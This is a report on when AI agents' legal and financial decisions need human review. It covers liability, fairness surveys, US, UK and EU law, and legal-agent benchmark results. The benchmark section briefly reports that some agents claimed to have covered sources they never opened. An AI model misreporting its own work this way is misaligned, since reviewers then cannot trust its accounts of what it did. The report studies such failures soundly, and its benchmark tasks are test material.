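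The law may also make it harder for people harmed by AI to recover damages. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, the legal scholar Charlotte Tschider argues that contract terms and existing rules on negligence and defective products distance the makers of AI from the harm it causes and make it harder to tell where the fault arose. She would shift liability from the person in the loop to the people outside it, who make the important choices about design and safety.

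Courts could make up for missing claims by awarding more than the victim lost. If one victim in ten recovers damages, an award of ten times the loss restores the company's incentive to prevent harm. This works only if the company can pay. A payments firm with $1 million in assets might use an agent that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, but the owners can lose only what the firm has. Their expected loss is therefore $1,000 a year, and they have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. The compulsory insurance that Catalini and colleagues favour would help if insurers charged a premium close to the full $20,000.

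Having a person review each case solves neither problem. The florist learns nothing from the reviewer's signature, and the reviewer's salary won't cover $20 million. But the reviewer can lose her job or professional licence, a penalty that works even when the firm is insolvent. A regulator could impose the same penalty on the executive who authorised the agent, and that executive had far more say over how it works. For errors that victims can't detect, a duty to notify the florist and give her the reasons would probably help more than either reviewing each case or penalising the executive.

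### Reasons and a chance to contest

The second argument for human review is that people deserve to hear why a decision went against them and to argue back. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, trace this idea to two legal philosophers. Lon Fuller thought adjudication differs from other ways of ordering society because the affected party can present proofs and arguments. Jeremy Waldron thinks legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

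If Fuller is right, a machine that can't respond to reasons can't adjudicate. That objection was stronger in the 1970s, when he wrote. Today's agents change their answers when someone gives them new evidence or a better argument, though bad arguments sometimes persuade them too.

Others object that it is degrading for a machine to decide anything important about a person, even if the person can put their case to it. In the strong version that Crootof and colleagues describe, a machine's decision reduces someone to a "data shadow", and only a human decision-maker can show proper respect. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky calls this view "neo-Luddite". Evidence about accuracy could not refute this view, but the view hardly applies when an agent refuses a company's invoice. In the weaker version, a human decision-maker matters because of what she does, such as listening or taking account of unusual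 circumstances.

On the weaker version, an ordinary review step does little for the florist, because the reviewer reads the file and the agent's answer, then approves the block before anyone has told her about it or heard her side. An appeal to a person who can reverse the decision would give her both reasons and a hearing, and the bank would need staff only for the disputed cases. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) bases the right to an explanation on this ability to contest. For the florist to contest the block, the explanation has to be specific enough to tell her which name the agent matched with hers and whether it compared dates of birth.

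Appeals come late, and many people never file one. Someone who has lost her only income may not be able to wait for an appeal. When a decision would do serious harm immediately, the affected person should have a say before it takes effect. This is an argument for a prior hearing, which internal sign-off by a human reviewer doesn't provide.

### What people regard as fair

Chen and colleagues also tested how fair ordinary people find human and AI judges. In September 2020 they gave each of 1,710 Americans a short story about John Smith, who wanted either a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning he could work out how much each factor had counted. They described both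 kinds of judge as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

The AI judge was rated 0.47 points lower than the human judge on average. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.31. In a second study, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points, and the same two changes raised the rating by 0.29 and 0.30. Both changes helped the AI judge about as much as the human one. An AI judge that offered both therefore matched a human who offered neither, but a human who offered both was still rated higher.

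The researchers then examined what explained the gap in the second study. Doubts about the AI's accuracy explained 29% of it and doubts about its thoroughness 27%. The feeling that John had not had his say explained only 2%. This breakdown rests on assumptions the researchers could not verify. If it is roughly right, people rate AI judges lower largely because they expect worse decisions from them, even after reading that the algorithm is very accurate. Much of the gap might then disappear if people believed AI was as accurate as a person, so the gap is doubtful support for an argument that is supposed to hold even when AI and people are equally accurate.

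*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found a similar gap in Germany among 4,250 people who read official decisions about refugee transfers, nursery places and university admissions. Some of the letters gave no reasons, some mentioned only general rules, and some gave a reason specific to the case, such as that the chosen nurseries had no free places. With no reasons or only general ones, automated decisions scored more than 0.47 points below human ones on a 7-point scale. With specific reasons, the gap was about 0.2. An automated letter with a specific reason scored an estimated 0.6 points or so higher than a human official's letter with no reasons. If an agency wants people to accept its decisions, its money may be better spent on improving the letters than on adding reviewers.

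The newest experiments tested the effect of human review. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 7,651 people about decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The third arrangement completely closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions among white and conservative participants, but only partly closed it among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated such hybrid decisions much like human ones.

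It made little difference how thoroughly the human reviewed the case. At a seminar, ACLE (2025), a research centre in Amsterdam, presented an earlier version of the study by Chen and colleagues. In that version, some participants read that the judge had reviewed the case thoroughly, and others read that the review was brief. Even the brief review closed the gap. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes people accept a flawed system. Green has a similar fear, and the finding means public approval is poor evidence that a review step protects anyone.

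All these participants judged stories about other people. Someone who has lost her own benefits or bank account may care more about who made the decision or how closely they examined her case.

### Choices that a vague rule leaves open

The third argument concerns standards such as "reasonable notice" and "material breach", which allow more than one defensible reading, so whoever applies them has to choose one. If the manufacturer ends a contract for material breach, it may lose a supplier it has used for ten years. Whether that is wise depends on what the company wants as well as on what the clause means, so it seems reasonable that someone with authority over the supplier relationship should decide.

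Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* similarly argues that judges need "conscience", the capacity to see that a legally correct result is unacceptable and to look for a way around it. The essay concedes that conscience rarely matters, which would leave much routine work for AI. But it adds that a seemingly routine case sometimes turns out to be about which values should prevail.

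The public doesn't clearly draw this line. In the first John Smith study, the human judge's advantage was only 0.20 points larger for sentencing, which involves moral judgment, than for the camera refund. That difference was not statistically significant, but the results are compatible with the advantage for sentencing being anywhere from 0.25 points smaller to 0.65 points larger.

A responsible person can make many of these choices in advance. The finance director could decide that the company will treat 60 days as reasonable notice and will end a contract over a late delivery only if production stops. The agent would then apply her policy the same way to every supplier, whereas different managers might not.

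The director's policy can't cover what she didn't foresee. Crootof and colleagues give the example of medical software designed on the assumption that a blood transfusion is available if needed, which is wrong for a patient who refuses transfusions on religious grounds. The director might likewise not have foreseen that a supplier would give only 50 days' notice because a flood had closed its office. A manager who knew about the flood would probably accept the short notice. An agent could do the same or ask the director, but only if it had information about the flood and recognised that her rule was never meant for such a case.

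## What the law requires

No general law in the US, the UK or the EU requires a person to approve each of an AI agent's decisions before it takes effect. Most relevant rules make a company or a professional responsible for the outcome and let them choose the process. The exceptions mainly concern the practice of law, judging and serious decisions about individuals. Even in these areas, the law often requires a person to be involved only after someone objects.

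### Contracts that nobody has read

American law does not require human review in the simplest case, forming a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a person or with another program, in the latter case "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act has much the same effect, provided the law attributes the program's action to the party it would bind.

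Suppose the bracket supplier's agent offers to renew the contract for three years at an 8% higher price, and the manufacturer's agent accepts overnight. The contract will probably be binding by the time the manufacturer's manager opens the file in the morning. If her agent accepted because it misread the price, UETA offers little help. Section 10 protects an individual who makes a mistake in dealing with a company's program, such as a customer who orders 100 boxes instead of 10 and gets no chance to correct the order. The manufacturer would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely lets a party out of a contract because of its own error unless the other side knew about the error or should have.

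UETA applies only if the parties have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can show that they have. The parties can also require review themselves, for example by agreeing that only a named officer's signature can amend the contract.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so the contracts it makes must bind someone else. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, explains that US law must attribute everything an agent does to a person or company, even when the agent does something neither its user nor its developer intended. He thinks this strains doctrines that assume intent, foreseeability and clear authority. UETA's drafters anticipated some of this in their official commentary. They treat the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results, but they also mention that software might one day learn from experience, and they leave courts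 to adapt. A user could argue that a truly bizarre contract is not binding, but would have little basis for disputing a routine renewal.

### Responsibility without a required reviewer

Consumer regulators take a similar approach. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The CMA enforces consumer law and can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

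The CMA asks for "a human in the loop" in its guidance, but its examples describe looser oversight. If an agent processes refunds, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers and check that it applies the right time limits and amounts. The guidance does not require that person to approve each refund beforehand. In this report's terms, the CMA wants a human on the loop who also checks past decisions. A company that knows only the phrase "a human in the loop" could easily build a more expensive process than the CMA requires.

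The CMA works with three other regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. On 30 October 2026 the four published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which shop or manage money for a consumer. When Meta launched such an agent in the UK in November, the CMA (2026) repeated that it is subject to the same consumer rules as any other product.

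Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, had already put the principle more bluntly, saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, also reports that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data when AI acts autonomously. The ICO opened a six-week call for evidence to inform guidance and a statutory code on agents, so more specific duties may follow.

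An earlier DRCF paper went further on decisions with legal consequences. According to *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the regulators wanted people to be truly involved in such decisions rather than rubber-stamp them, with clear thresholds for when an agent must defer to a person. That supports escalating some decisions to a person more than it supports requiring human approval for every decision.

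American consumer law seems to work the same way. In *A view from DC*, an October 2026 opinion piece about the Federal Trade Commission, Zweifel-Keegan writes that a company's consumer-protection liability covers what its autonomous agents do.

### Banks and other financial firms

Financial regulators care more about naming a responsible person than about having that person read every decision. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the FCA will apply its existing senior managers regime to agents. Under that regime, each important area of a bank has a named executive, whom the FCA can penalise for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The UK therefore already has a version of the penalty on the authorising executive, and it can apply even if that executive never saw the florist's file.

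The banks have asked for clearer rules. Their trade body, UK Finance (2025), complained that expectations about humans in the loop were unclear and could be "fundamentally at odds" with agents, whose purpose is to act. JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* noted in early 2026 that the FCA had not suggested any AI-specific rules.

In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange borrowing, help make payments or take investment decisions for consumers. The FCA also wants clear limits on what agents may do (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026). All this mostly concerns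 agents that deal with customers or act for them, and it does not directly settle whether a bank's internal agent may clear a sanctions alert by itself.

US anti-money-laundering law requires a bank to have internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit function, but does not require the officer to approve each decision. Under US sanctions law, the Treasury can fine a company for a prohibited payment without proving that anyone knew it was prohibited. A reviewer's approval is no defence, although the Treasury considers the quality of the compliance programme when it sets a penalty.

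The UK's Money Laundering Regulations of 2017 require a person's judgment at one point. When staff report a suspicion internally, the bank's nominated officer must consider the report and decide whether it is well founded. The regulations do not require a person to review the transactions that software clears. For catching errors, human review matters more for these transactions, because outsiders seldom report a wrongly cleared payment.

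A stricter rule will apply in the EU from 10 July 2027. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will let banks use automated decisions, including those of AI systems, but will require "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to accept or refuse a customer, end the relationship, or change how closely the bank checks a customer. The person's job is to make sure the decision is accurate and appropriate. Customers will also be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. If the florist's bank were in Lyon and its agent proposed to close her account, a person would have to examine the case. It is less clear whether that has to happen before the closure takes effect, but the purpose of the rule suggests that it should.

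The FCA may hold itself to a stricter standard than it applies to banks. It commissioned the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance, which considers how the regulator could use agents to screen firms' submissions. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* describes a proposed model in which the AI consults people or seeks their approval, so that human supervisors remain responsible for key decisions.

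### Significant decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or a welfare benefit normally qualifies. Article 22 does not cover the supplier's price rise, because the supplier is a company and the GDPR protects only living people.

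Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the person express their view, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. An organisation must therefore choose between involving a human from the start and qualifying for an exception, which usually means providing human intervention on request. The second option is much cheaper if few people object.

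Lawyers sometimes describe Article 22 more broadly. ACC Docket's *Advising on Agentic AI*, written for in-house counsel, cites it as an expression of the "human in the loop" principle and advises companies to monitor agents closely before the agents make important decisions. This advice is sensible for decisions about job applicants, but Article 22 is no reason to have a person approve invoices from a company.

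A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. EU data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the machine's answer without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

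The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for more information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the lender would be unable to explain how the score was calculated, and the agency would have no duty to do so.

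The judgment matters to vendors of compliance software. If a vendor's agent gives the florist a risk score and the bank nearly always blocks accounts with high scores, the vendor may have made the decision, even though a bank employee blocked the account. The court left open how heavily a customer must rely on a score before the vendor counts as the decision-maker. A bank can probably use the score as one factor among several, but it should be able to point to cases where its staff did not follow the score.

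In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception so that a company could rely on it even if a person could have made the same decision. The change would make automation easier to justify but would not remove the right to human intervention.

Britain has already gone further than the EU in allowing automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

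The UK act treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A reviewer who agrees with a profile 999 times in 1,000 may be doing her job well, because the profile may be that accurate, but the organisation will want a record of what she looked at.

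California gives the most detailed definition of real review. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which it does when a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must

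- know how to interpret and use the output,
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

The rules on automated decisions don't apply to a business that passes this test for every decision. A business that fails it must give notice, explain its decisions on request and usually let people opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules therefore give businesses a reason to keep human review but don't require it.

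The second part of the test, which requires the reviewer to analyse other relevant information, is the hardest to meet. A loan officer who approves ninety of an agent's refusals in a morning may understand the output and have the power to change it. But if she never opens the applicants' files, she has not analysed that information, and the lender is using automated decision-making.

These tests cover the reviewer's competence, authority and attention, which a regulator can check from job descriptions and logs. None of them requires the organisation to measure what share of the agent's errors the reviewer catches. A well-trained reviewer who studies every file would satisfy the California test even if they missed most of the errors.

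### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The Act also requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

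Most high-risk systems could meet these requirements with a human on the loop. Article 14 requires prior human approval only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This suggests that the drafters deliberately left out such a requirement for other high-risk systems.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The preamble adds that the final decision in court must remain "human-driven". Systems for administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, are not included. The list also covers systems that decide who gets public benefits, judge people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, but the creditworthiness category excludes systems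 that detect financial fraud.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what it is for. A manufacturer's AI contract agent is not on the high-risk list, nor is a law firm's research tool in ordinary use, so Ohm's example of AI automating compliance with the Act itself would not usually involve a high-risk system. Much of the work that companies most want to automate also falls outside the category.

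Even where the Act applies, an overseer may not have enough information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for recruitment software (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). The company that builds such software on another firm's language model is responsible for compliance but may lack technical details about the model. Punzi and colleagues warn that employers may then struggle to oversee the system meaningfully. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but an employer would find it hard to provide one if its supplier lacks the necessary information.

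None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, so the delay does not allow a lender in the EU to automate every refusal.

### Lawyers, courts and the practice of law

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most US states follow in some form, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool reasonably well and verify its output, but how much they verify depends on the tool and the task. In an example close to the manufacturer's problem, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts does not necessarily have to read them all, provided the lawyer has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand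 and found them accurate.

The leading ethics opinion for American lawyers thus allows sampling instead of complete review, at least for some work. But lawyers may not rely on AI alone for tasks that require professional judgment, such as advising clients or negotiating their claims. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities decide which rules bind the lawyers they license.

Williams points out that this flexible standard requires evidence about how often a tool fails at a given task, how badly, and how easily someone can spot the failure. New York's bar association has admitted that independent benchmarks are not available. A firm can still test a tool on its own contracts, as the ABA suggests, but a sole practitioner may have too few contracts to learn much.

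California's bar is stricter about agents. The State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* forbids lawyers from letting an agent make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice, or prepare and file pleadings without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review". This guidance replaces guidance from 2023 and now covers both generative and agentic AI, according to Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use*. On a natural reading, an agent may not send a client advice that no lawyer has reviewed, however accurate the agent is.

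The state's proposed conduct rules are vaguer. In an August 2025 letter, the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar of California to consider agentic tools specifically. The bar's subsequent *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* never uses the term "agentic AI", according to the Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*. The draft instead addresses AI through lawyers' existing duties. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* likewise treats AI as creating no new ethical duties and leaves lawyers fully responsible for their work.

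The Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion No 2026-208* (2026) concerns agents that recruit and sign up new clients for a law firm and can create further agents without human input. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) explains that the lawyer must supervise the company that provides the service, rather than treat the software as an assistant. Closely overseeing a provider is different from reading each conversation before the agent replies.

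New York's rules on court papers are the most explicit. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161 of the court rules, in force since 1 June. Part 161 lets lawyers and parties use AI to prepare papers and discourages courts from making them disclose it. Under older rules, anyone who signs a paper already certifies that it contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument. A model rule in the appendix adds that anyone who uses AI must "carefully review the paper" and ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Under the model rule, the signature also certifies that this review took place.

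This additional certificate applies only in courts that adopt the model rule. *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026), the court system's notice to lawyers, describes the review as a general requirement, but the order lets each court decide whether to impose it. Lawyers would be wise to do the review anyway, because the older duties apply everywhere and courts have sanctioned many lawyers for false citations.

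Where a court has adopted the model rule, an agent cannot properly file a brief by itself. If it attached a lawyer's stored signature to a brief nobody had read, the lawyer would be certifying a review that never happened. But the certificate covers only fabricated content. A brief with ten genuine citations that misses the controlling case could pass this review, although the lawyer might still breach the duty of competence. New York's clearest review requirement thus covers errors in what a brief says, which are easier for software to check than omissions.

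Williams describes guidance for New York judges under which they may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should independently validate AI output before relying on it. The courts' internal policy also treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing. Of the rules in this section, the guidance for judges most clearly reserves the decision for a person.

Limits on who may practise law could also keep a lawyer involved. American states restrict legal practice to licensed lawyers, so a company that sells legal advice written entirely by an agent may be practising law illegally. The rules vary by state, and Texas excludes software from its definition of legal practice if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. England reserves conducting litigation for lawyers, but not giving legal advice about a contract.

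These limits hardly affect a company that uses an agent to read its own contracts. Its purchasing staff interpret pricing clauses every day without law degrees. But if a dispute reaches court, American courts generally require a corporation to appear through a licensed lawyer.

Automation might even reduce the work that only lawyers may do. In 2015 a federal appeals court revived the overtime claim of David Lola, a lawyer who reviewed documents for the firm Skadden under close instructions. Practising lawyers have no right to overtime pay, so the case turned on whether he was practising law. The court noted that both sides agreed that someone who only does tasks a machine could do entirely is not practising law. That principle seemed to cover little work when machines could sort documents by keyword. Courts are unlikely to extend it to everything an agent can do in 2026, because little of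 a lawyer's desk work might then count as practising law.

### The rules compared

The table shows the law as of December 2026. "Prior review" means a person must approve or change the particular decision before it takes effect.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Prior review required? | What counts as review |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA section 14 (49 US states) | Contracts that software forms | No | Nothing, unless the parties agree otherwise |
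| CMA guidance (UK) | Agents' dealings with consumers | No | Regular checks by someone with appropriate experience |
| Senior managers regime (UK) | Regulated financial business | No | An executive's reasonable steps to prevent breaches |
| Money Laundering Regulations 2017 (UK) | Internal reports of suspicion | Yes, for the nominated officer's decision | Considering the report in light of the available information |
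| EU anti-money-laundering regulation (from July 2027) | Accepting, refusing or dropping customers; changing the level of checks | Probably | Meaningful intervention to ensure accuracy and appropriateness |
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Significant decisions about individuals | Yes, unless an exception applies | Real influence by someone able to change the result |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Significant decisions about individuals | Usually no; human intervention on request | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision |
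| California privacy rules (existing users must comply by January 2027) | Finance, housing, education, employment, healthcare | No, but skipping it triggers other duties | Understanding the output, analysing it with other information, authority to change the decision |
| EU AI Act Article 14 (listed uses from December 2027) | High-risk uses, including courts, benefits and credit | Generally no; two people for remote biometric identification | Ability to understand, override and stop the system |
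| ABA Formal Opinion 512 (advisory) | US lawyers' use of generative AI | Depends on tool and task; yes for work needing professional judgment | Verification in proportion to the task, sometimes by testing a sample |
| State Bar of California guidance | Legal determinations, advice and pleadings by lawyers' agents | Yes, on a natural reading | Meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer |
| New York Part 161, model rule | Court papers prepared with AI, where a court adopts the rule | Yes | Careful reading and an independent check for fabricated material |
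| New York guidance for judges | Judicial decisions | Yes | The judge's own judgment and validation of AI output |

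## How often AI agents get legal work right

Whether human review is worth its cost depends partly on how often the agent is wrong (p in the break-even rule). Results from the main public tests are mixed. On long legal assignments, the best agent now meets about 94% of the requirements but fully completes only about a fifth of the assignments.

### Assignments from large law firms

In May 2026 Harvey released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), a set of about 1,250 assignments like those a partner at a large law firm gives an associate. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one about the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. The agent gets a folder with eight important contracts and some less relevant papers. It must find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger and write a memo for the deal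 team and the board. The rubric has 57 requirements covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. One requirement is to notice that a licence stops being exclusive after the sale. Others concern the severity of a risk, the money at stake or the recommended next step.

In its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests agents on 120 private LAB tasks, five from each of 24 practice areas. Three AI judges grade each piece of work. A task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning an error that conflicts with the source documents and would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Otherwise, the score is the share of judges who find that the work meets every requirement. The table shows some of the leading systems in early December 2026, each at its highest listed setting.

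| System | All-pass rate, after the hallucination check | Criterion pass rate | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 | Not listed |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 | $8.20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
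| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

A company that chose an agent by criterion pass rate would pick Muse Spark 1.3, which makes more than three material errors in every two tasks. Astra for Law makes about one in every thirty tasks. The rubric lists what the work should contain, so an agent can meet nearly every criterion and still add something false.

Astra for Law rarely hallucinates, so hallucinations can explain only a few of its failures. In the other failed tasks, its work omits something the rubric requires or covers it inadequately. Omissions are the hardest errors for a reviewer to find.

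The ranking depends on who does the grading. *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), from another benchmarking firm, Vals AI, also uses 120 private LAB tasks, but with two different judges and no stated hallucination check. Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with an all-pass rate of 27.1%. Meta's Wonder Full scores 23.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra 16.3%, the reverse of their order in the table. The lack of a stated check may explain part of the reversal, though Vals AI warns that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis. Vals AI also reports that Harvey has removed 17 impossible requirements. Under all-pass grading, an agent fails a task if it misses even one requirement, so these requirements caused some of the failures in earlier results.

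For *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) ran agents 12,510 times on the public LAB tasks. Stronger models met more requirements but still seldom completed a task, and the best ordinary set-up completed about one in eight. Five problems accounted for roughly two thirds of the failures: missing facts, wrong numbers and dates, misused legal rules, incomplete coverage and the wrong form of document. Some agents claimed to have covered sources they never opened.

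Many of these failures look preventable. When Geng and Liu gave the agents written procedures and automatic checks of dates, figures and citations, one model went from 47 completed tasks to 137. They were testing their own product, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gain. But *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports a similar effect in Harvey's first tests, where the best model completed only 7.1% of tasks. Agents that checked a draft and then revised it had all-pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average.

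### Questions of law

LAB gives the agent all the documents it needs, but in legal research the agent also has to find the law. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 open-ended questions about US law, written and reviewed by 15 practising attorneys. In one question, a haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers, the cooling fails and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The agent must say whether the company can stop paying the leasing firm. Agents can search the web and a database of court decisions for up to three hours. An answer passes only if its citations are valid and it meets every requirement, with about nine requirements per question on average.

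The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions, and the weakest passed 12.6%. The attorneys gave more weight to the most important requirements, such as the central legal conclusion. Across all the models, answers missed at least one of these requirements on 29.5% of questions. Another 4.3% of answers met every requirement but cited an invalid source.

The models passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as when courts disagreed or two sets of rules overlapped, and 29.9% of the rest. The gap remained after Drozdov and colleagues allowed for the number of requirements and sources. Access to research tools mattered even more. Without these tools, Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 8.7%, which is a good reason not to let an agent answer legal questions from memory.

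Newer models do better. On 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.8%, compared with 43.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. The leaderboard appears to use only 208 of the questions, which would put Gemini one question ahead of the three models tied for second. One of those three, Muse Spark 1.3, costs $0.59 and takes about five minutes per question, while another, Claude Fable 5.1, costs $23.06 and takes nearly an hour.

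Scores also differ widely by area of law. The best are 80% in health law, 62.8% in business and commercial law and 45.5% in family law, though the family law figure comes from only 22 questions. Every model in Vals AI's breakdown is still weak at handling conflicting authorities.

### Why 94% can become 21%

A small error rate per requirement adds up over a long rubric. If an agent meets each requirement 94.4% of the time, and the 57 requirements in the software deal are independent, it meets all of them with probability

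0.944⁵⁷ ≈ 3.7%

Astra for Law's actual score of 20.8% is more than five times as high, which suggests that its misses are concentrated in some tasks, while others go entirely right. The rubric's design makes this likely. In the software deal, each of the nine legal issues has four to nine requirements, and an agent that overlooks an issue fails all of them. If the requirements for each issue always passed or failed together, the rubric would in effect contain nine tests, and the agent would pass them all about 60% of the time (0.944⁹). The real score lies between these two extremes. Rubrics also vary in length, and short ones are easier to pass, which raises the average.

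If every rubric had 57 requirements, Astra for Law would miss about three per task on average. It misses none in a fifth of tasks, so it would miss an average of about four in the rest. Clustered misses are better for a reviewer than scattered ones, because more drafts need no correction and a reviewer who finds one gap has reason to look for others in the same draft.

The two benchmarks' all-pass rates also can't be compared directly, because their tasks have different numbers of requirements. On Legal Research Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 earned only 85.4% of the available points but met every requirement on 42.9% of the questions, mainly because each question had far fewer requirements than tasks on the other benchmark. On Legal Research Bench itself, the models passed 41.8% of questions with six or fewer requirements and 15.2% of those with thirteen or more.

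### The right score for a yes-or-no decision

Harvey defends all-pass grading by arguing that a report naming eight of a deal's ten risks is not 80% useful, since a missing risk could change the price. That seems right for a memo that someone will use to decide on a large purchase, but less obviously so for the bracket manufacturer, whose agent only has to decide whether to pay an invoice. If the agent correctly approves the 4% increase but forgets to state the month of the index figure, it fails an all-pass rubric even though the omission costs the company nothing.

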